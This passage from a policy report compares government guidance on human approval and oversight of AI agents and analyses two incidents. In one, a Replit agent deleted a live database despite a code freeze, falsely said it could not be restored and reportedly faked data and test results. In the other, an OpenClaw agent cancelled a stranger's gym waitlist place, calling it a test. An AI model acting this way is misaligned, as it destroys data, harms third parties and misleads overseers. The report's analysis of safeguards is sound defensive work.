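| What a person must be able to do | Approve high-stakes or irreversible actions | Approve high-impact actions | Understand, override and stop the system |
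| Could the invoice agent pay suppliers? | Yes, with suitable limits and approvals | Hard to justify, since payments are seldom low-risk | Probably not covered, since paying invoices is not a listed use |

The clearest disagreement is over whether an agent should handle payments at all. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring approval. It also describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval, and presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good controls. The Five Eyes agencies use an agent with access to financial systems as a warning. They also explain how to control high-impact actions, though an organisation that followed their main advice would rarely need these controls. The controls may be meant partly for agents that start with a low-risk task and move on to something more dangerous,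 which the agencies tell designers to prevent.

They also differ over how closely people should oversee agents. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is "impractical at scale" and recommends approval at selected points, backed by automated monitoring. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, addressing public bodies with professional staff, accepts either in-the-loop or on-the-loop oversight, while the Australian Signals Directorate advises people at home to keep a person in the loop.

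Some of IMDA's advice also conflicts with the evidence on approval. It recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, but reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw more of the facts. IMDA does want requests to include useful details, such as the risk involved, so a company could follow both the advice and the evidence by putting the most important detail first.

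Common practice is looser than either set of voluntary guidance. Anthropic's auto mode and Microsoft's automatic approvals reduce the number of actions a person approves. Administrators can also authorise a connection once for everyone, whereas the Five Eyes agencies want a check at each request. Even in IMDA's own case studies, Stability Solutions designed its internal system of 26 agents to access as much information as possible. The company did this because agents that know about several teams' plans can prevent clashes between them, but an attacker who took over the system could learn a great deal.

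Article 14 comes closest to common practice, because a person who monitors a system and can stop it may meet much of the requirement without approving any of its actions. This makes the article easier to comply with, but it offers little protection against actions that finish before anyone can react.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change a live system, the agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

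The freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation. SaaStr says these included 11 warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the test and live versions of its app shared one database. The most important missing limit was on write access, because the agent could change live data while it was still experimenting.

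Requiring Lemkin's approval might have helped if the software had held the command until he answered. He had already told the agent not to proceed without approval, and he would almost certainly have refused a request to delete 1,206 live records. But if he had been asked to approve a reset of the test database, he might have agreed, since he thought it was separate from the live one. He had also spent more than 100 hours on the project, so approval fatigue could have led him to approve it. Separating the databases would have protected the records even if he had approved the command.

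A rehearsed recovery would have helped too. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, so its own reports of what it had done were unreliable. Even a successful restoration can have a downside, since Replit's instructions, as quoted by The Stack, warned that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits.

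Replit responded by separating test and live databases, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database that Replit manages. When users publish a new version, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets them test on a copy, and applies the changes only after they approve them.

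These measures still rely partly on the user. If someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit prompts them, the table's data is lost. Some older apps also stayed exposed for longer because copying an app also copied its database connection. The original and the copy used the same data until Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

### A stranger's place on a waiting list

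The second incident involved a much smaller loss. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from the gym's waiting list. ABC News reported the story on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the incident the next day.

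Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to the ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent replied that it had tested cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, "and it actually went through". This moved Bird up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not put the other person back.

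The evidence is weaker than in the Replit case because it rests on Bird's own account. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republishes a BBC report, says the events took place in April and that Bird has since deleted his blog post about them. He also declined a BBC interview. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism. The case is still a useful test of the guidance, even if some details turn out to be wrong.

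Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the gym incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. If Bird's account is right, the agent had little security to bypass, because the gym's software did not check whether customers were cancelling their own reservations. That check was the main missing limit, and only the gym or its software supplier could have added it.

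IMDA's rule that an agent should have no more access than its user would not have prevented the cancellation, because the booking system would apparently have accepted the same request from Bird himself. Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would not have helped much either, since few people would consider booking a gym class risky, even though the booking system let the agent affect other people.

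Bird could have limited the agent to two tools, one for booking a class and one for cancelling his own bookings. But people use OpenClaw because it can handle all sorts of tasks without a separate tool for each. In a May 2026 case study, IMDA notes that OpenClaw's settings are permissive by default and recommends tightening them, having the system enforce human approval, and not leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods.

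An approval prompt would probably have helped if it had made clear that the agent was about to cancel a stranger's reservation, which Bird says he never intended. But the agent described the cancellation as a test, and a request for permission to "test the waiting list" might have seemed harmless. Bird also stood to gain from the cancellation, which made him a poor judge of whether it was fair to the other customer.

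The case also shows why a company should test whether an action is reversible before letting an agent take it. The agent could remove someone from the list but not restore them, even though cancelling a booking sounds easy to undo because the customer can usually book again. The invoice agent could have the same problem if it were able to delete a supplier's record but not recreate the payment history.

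Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse to do this sort of thing. Such refusals would make these incidents less common, but the gym would still depend on the judgement of every agent its customers used. An approval prompt would have let Bird refuse, but the person at the top of the waiting list would never have seen it and had only the gym's software to protect their place.
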